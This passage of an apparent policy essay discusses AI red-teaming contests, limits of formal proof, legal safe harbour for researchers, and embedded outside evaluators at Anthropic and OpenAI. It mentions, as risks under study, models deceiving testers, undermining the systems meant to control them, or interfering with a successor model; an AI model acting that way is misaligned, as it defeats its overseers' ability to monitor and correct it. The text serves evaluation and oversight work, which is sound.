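Recording how long each success takes also helps. If the first jailbreak takes two hours, the next takes 40 hours after a repair, and the one after that takes 900 hours, the safeguard is getting harder to beat. These times are more informative than three separate success rates, though people with better AI tools may need far less time next year.

### What proof can add

A smart contract team can use formal proof to cover inputs that no attacker tried, but a developer can't yet prove that a large language model will never help someone make a weapon.

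Part of the problem is size, because a model's output depends on billions of numbers and a conversation can take more forms than any computer could check one by one. A prover has to reason about huge groups of inputs together, and small uncertainties grow as it works through the network's layers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves minimum accuracies for tiny networks with the same basic design as a language model, trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. AI has become much better at writing proofs since then, so size may become less of an obstacle.

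Better proof-writing won't settle what to prove. "The sum of the balances never exceeds the assets held" has an exact meaning, but whether "the model never gives serious help with a weapon" is true depends on what the person already knows, what else they can find, and whether the answer is correct. A developer could substitute a precise rule, such as never producing certain words, but an attacker could ask for the same information in other words.

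Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an agent can make payments, but a separate program rejects any payment that would take the day's total above $100. The developer could prove that this limit holds whatever the model outputs. An attacker might still get the agent to pay the wrong person, but couldn't take more than $100 a day through that program. Developers should put as many of the important limits as they can in such code, because the proof then doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

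A developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, might claim that the system's safeguards would stop a determined amateur from getting serious help with a biological weapon. One success in a red-teaming contest can disprove this claim. If nobody succeeds, the developer can conclude only that people with certain skills, tools and rewards failed to break a particular version in a certain number of hours. The rest of the argument needs other evidence, such as tests of how much the model knows and how quickly staff would notice and stop an attack.

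### Protecting researchers nobody invited

Most people who find a flaw in a model aren't taking part in a bounty program. To test whether a safeguard works, they have to ask the model for things that the company's terms of service may forbid, so they risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows reasonable disclosure rules, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. The paper calls the second promise a technical safe harbour. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little help to someone who can no longer use the model. Attackers could claim to be researchers, so the paper proposes letting independent organisations, such as universities, vouch for people and giving anyone who is suspended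 a way to appeal.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds three proposals for handling the reports: a standard form for describing a flaw, disclosure programmes that accept more than ordinary security bugs, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw might affect. The last proposal seems especially useful because attacks often work on several models, and a researcher who finds such an attack today may have to work out which companies to tell.

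Companies have adopted parts of this. According to the 2024 paper, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to some research on model safety, though the scope of that protection remained unclear. OpenAI now has a safety bounty as well as a security bounty and the private biology programme. Anthropic publishes a reporting form on HackerOne and a link to its responsible disclosure policy. A reporting form doesn't by itself give anyone permission to look for flaws. Before they start, researchers should check that a policy covers tests of the model's behaviour, not only tests of the company's websites and servers.

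AI companies could make a public offer like the Safe Harbor Agreement for smart contracts, but it would have to apply long before any harm occurs, not only during an attack. Like that agreement, it couldn't bind prosecutors.

A non-disclosure agreement may prevent a participant in a private bounty from warning anyone about a jailbreak they reported, even if the company fixes it badly or not at all. The company could keep the method secret and still let participants say, after perhaps 90 days, that they found a serious flaw and whether it still works.

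### Open crowds and appointed assessors

Contestants who attack a finished product can't see how the company trained it or how staff use unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise before release, for example if a model used inside the company tries to interfere with its successor. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test through a chat window. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it is plainly right about what outsiders can see.

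In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few outside organisations work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories they have agreed beforehand. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

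An early result shows how these redactions can limit what readers can check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement on the points where the evidence matters most, whereas they could check a smart contract exploit by running the proof of concept themselves.

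OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

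The agreements differ in what they let the assessors do:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Agreed categories, which Anthropic applies | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
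| Other limits | – | Claims from talks with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for attempts by models to undermine the systems meant to control them. The team will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. A public contest could help only with finding out whether tests can provoke them.

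Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. It isn't taking payment, although OpenAI provides computing and equipment. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, which is a serious gap because the risks of such models are the main reason to work inside a company. Its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the management will at least see those results.

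The other two pilots are harder to classify. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work, but praises the choice of all four organisations. Mowshowitz also concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, and the terms seem to make this clear.

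Appointed assessors depend on the company in ways that an anonymous crowd doesn't. Those who want to return next year have some reason to avoid a fight over access. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. Yet *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses use AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic accepts in the same announcement that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could help.

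A developer can make its contests more believable by using outside assessors. They could check that participants attacked the same version customers use, that the developer counted every successful attack, and that its fixes stop new variations as well as the attacks originally reported. They could do this even when the attacks are too dangerous to publish or the participants have signed non-disclosure agreements. The developer would have to show them the complete record of attempts and let them say publicly if anything was missing.
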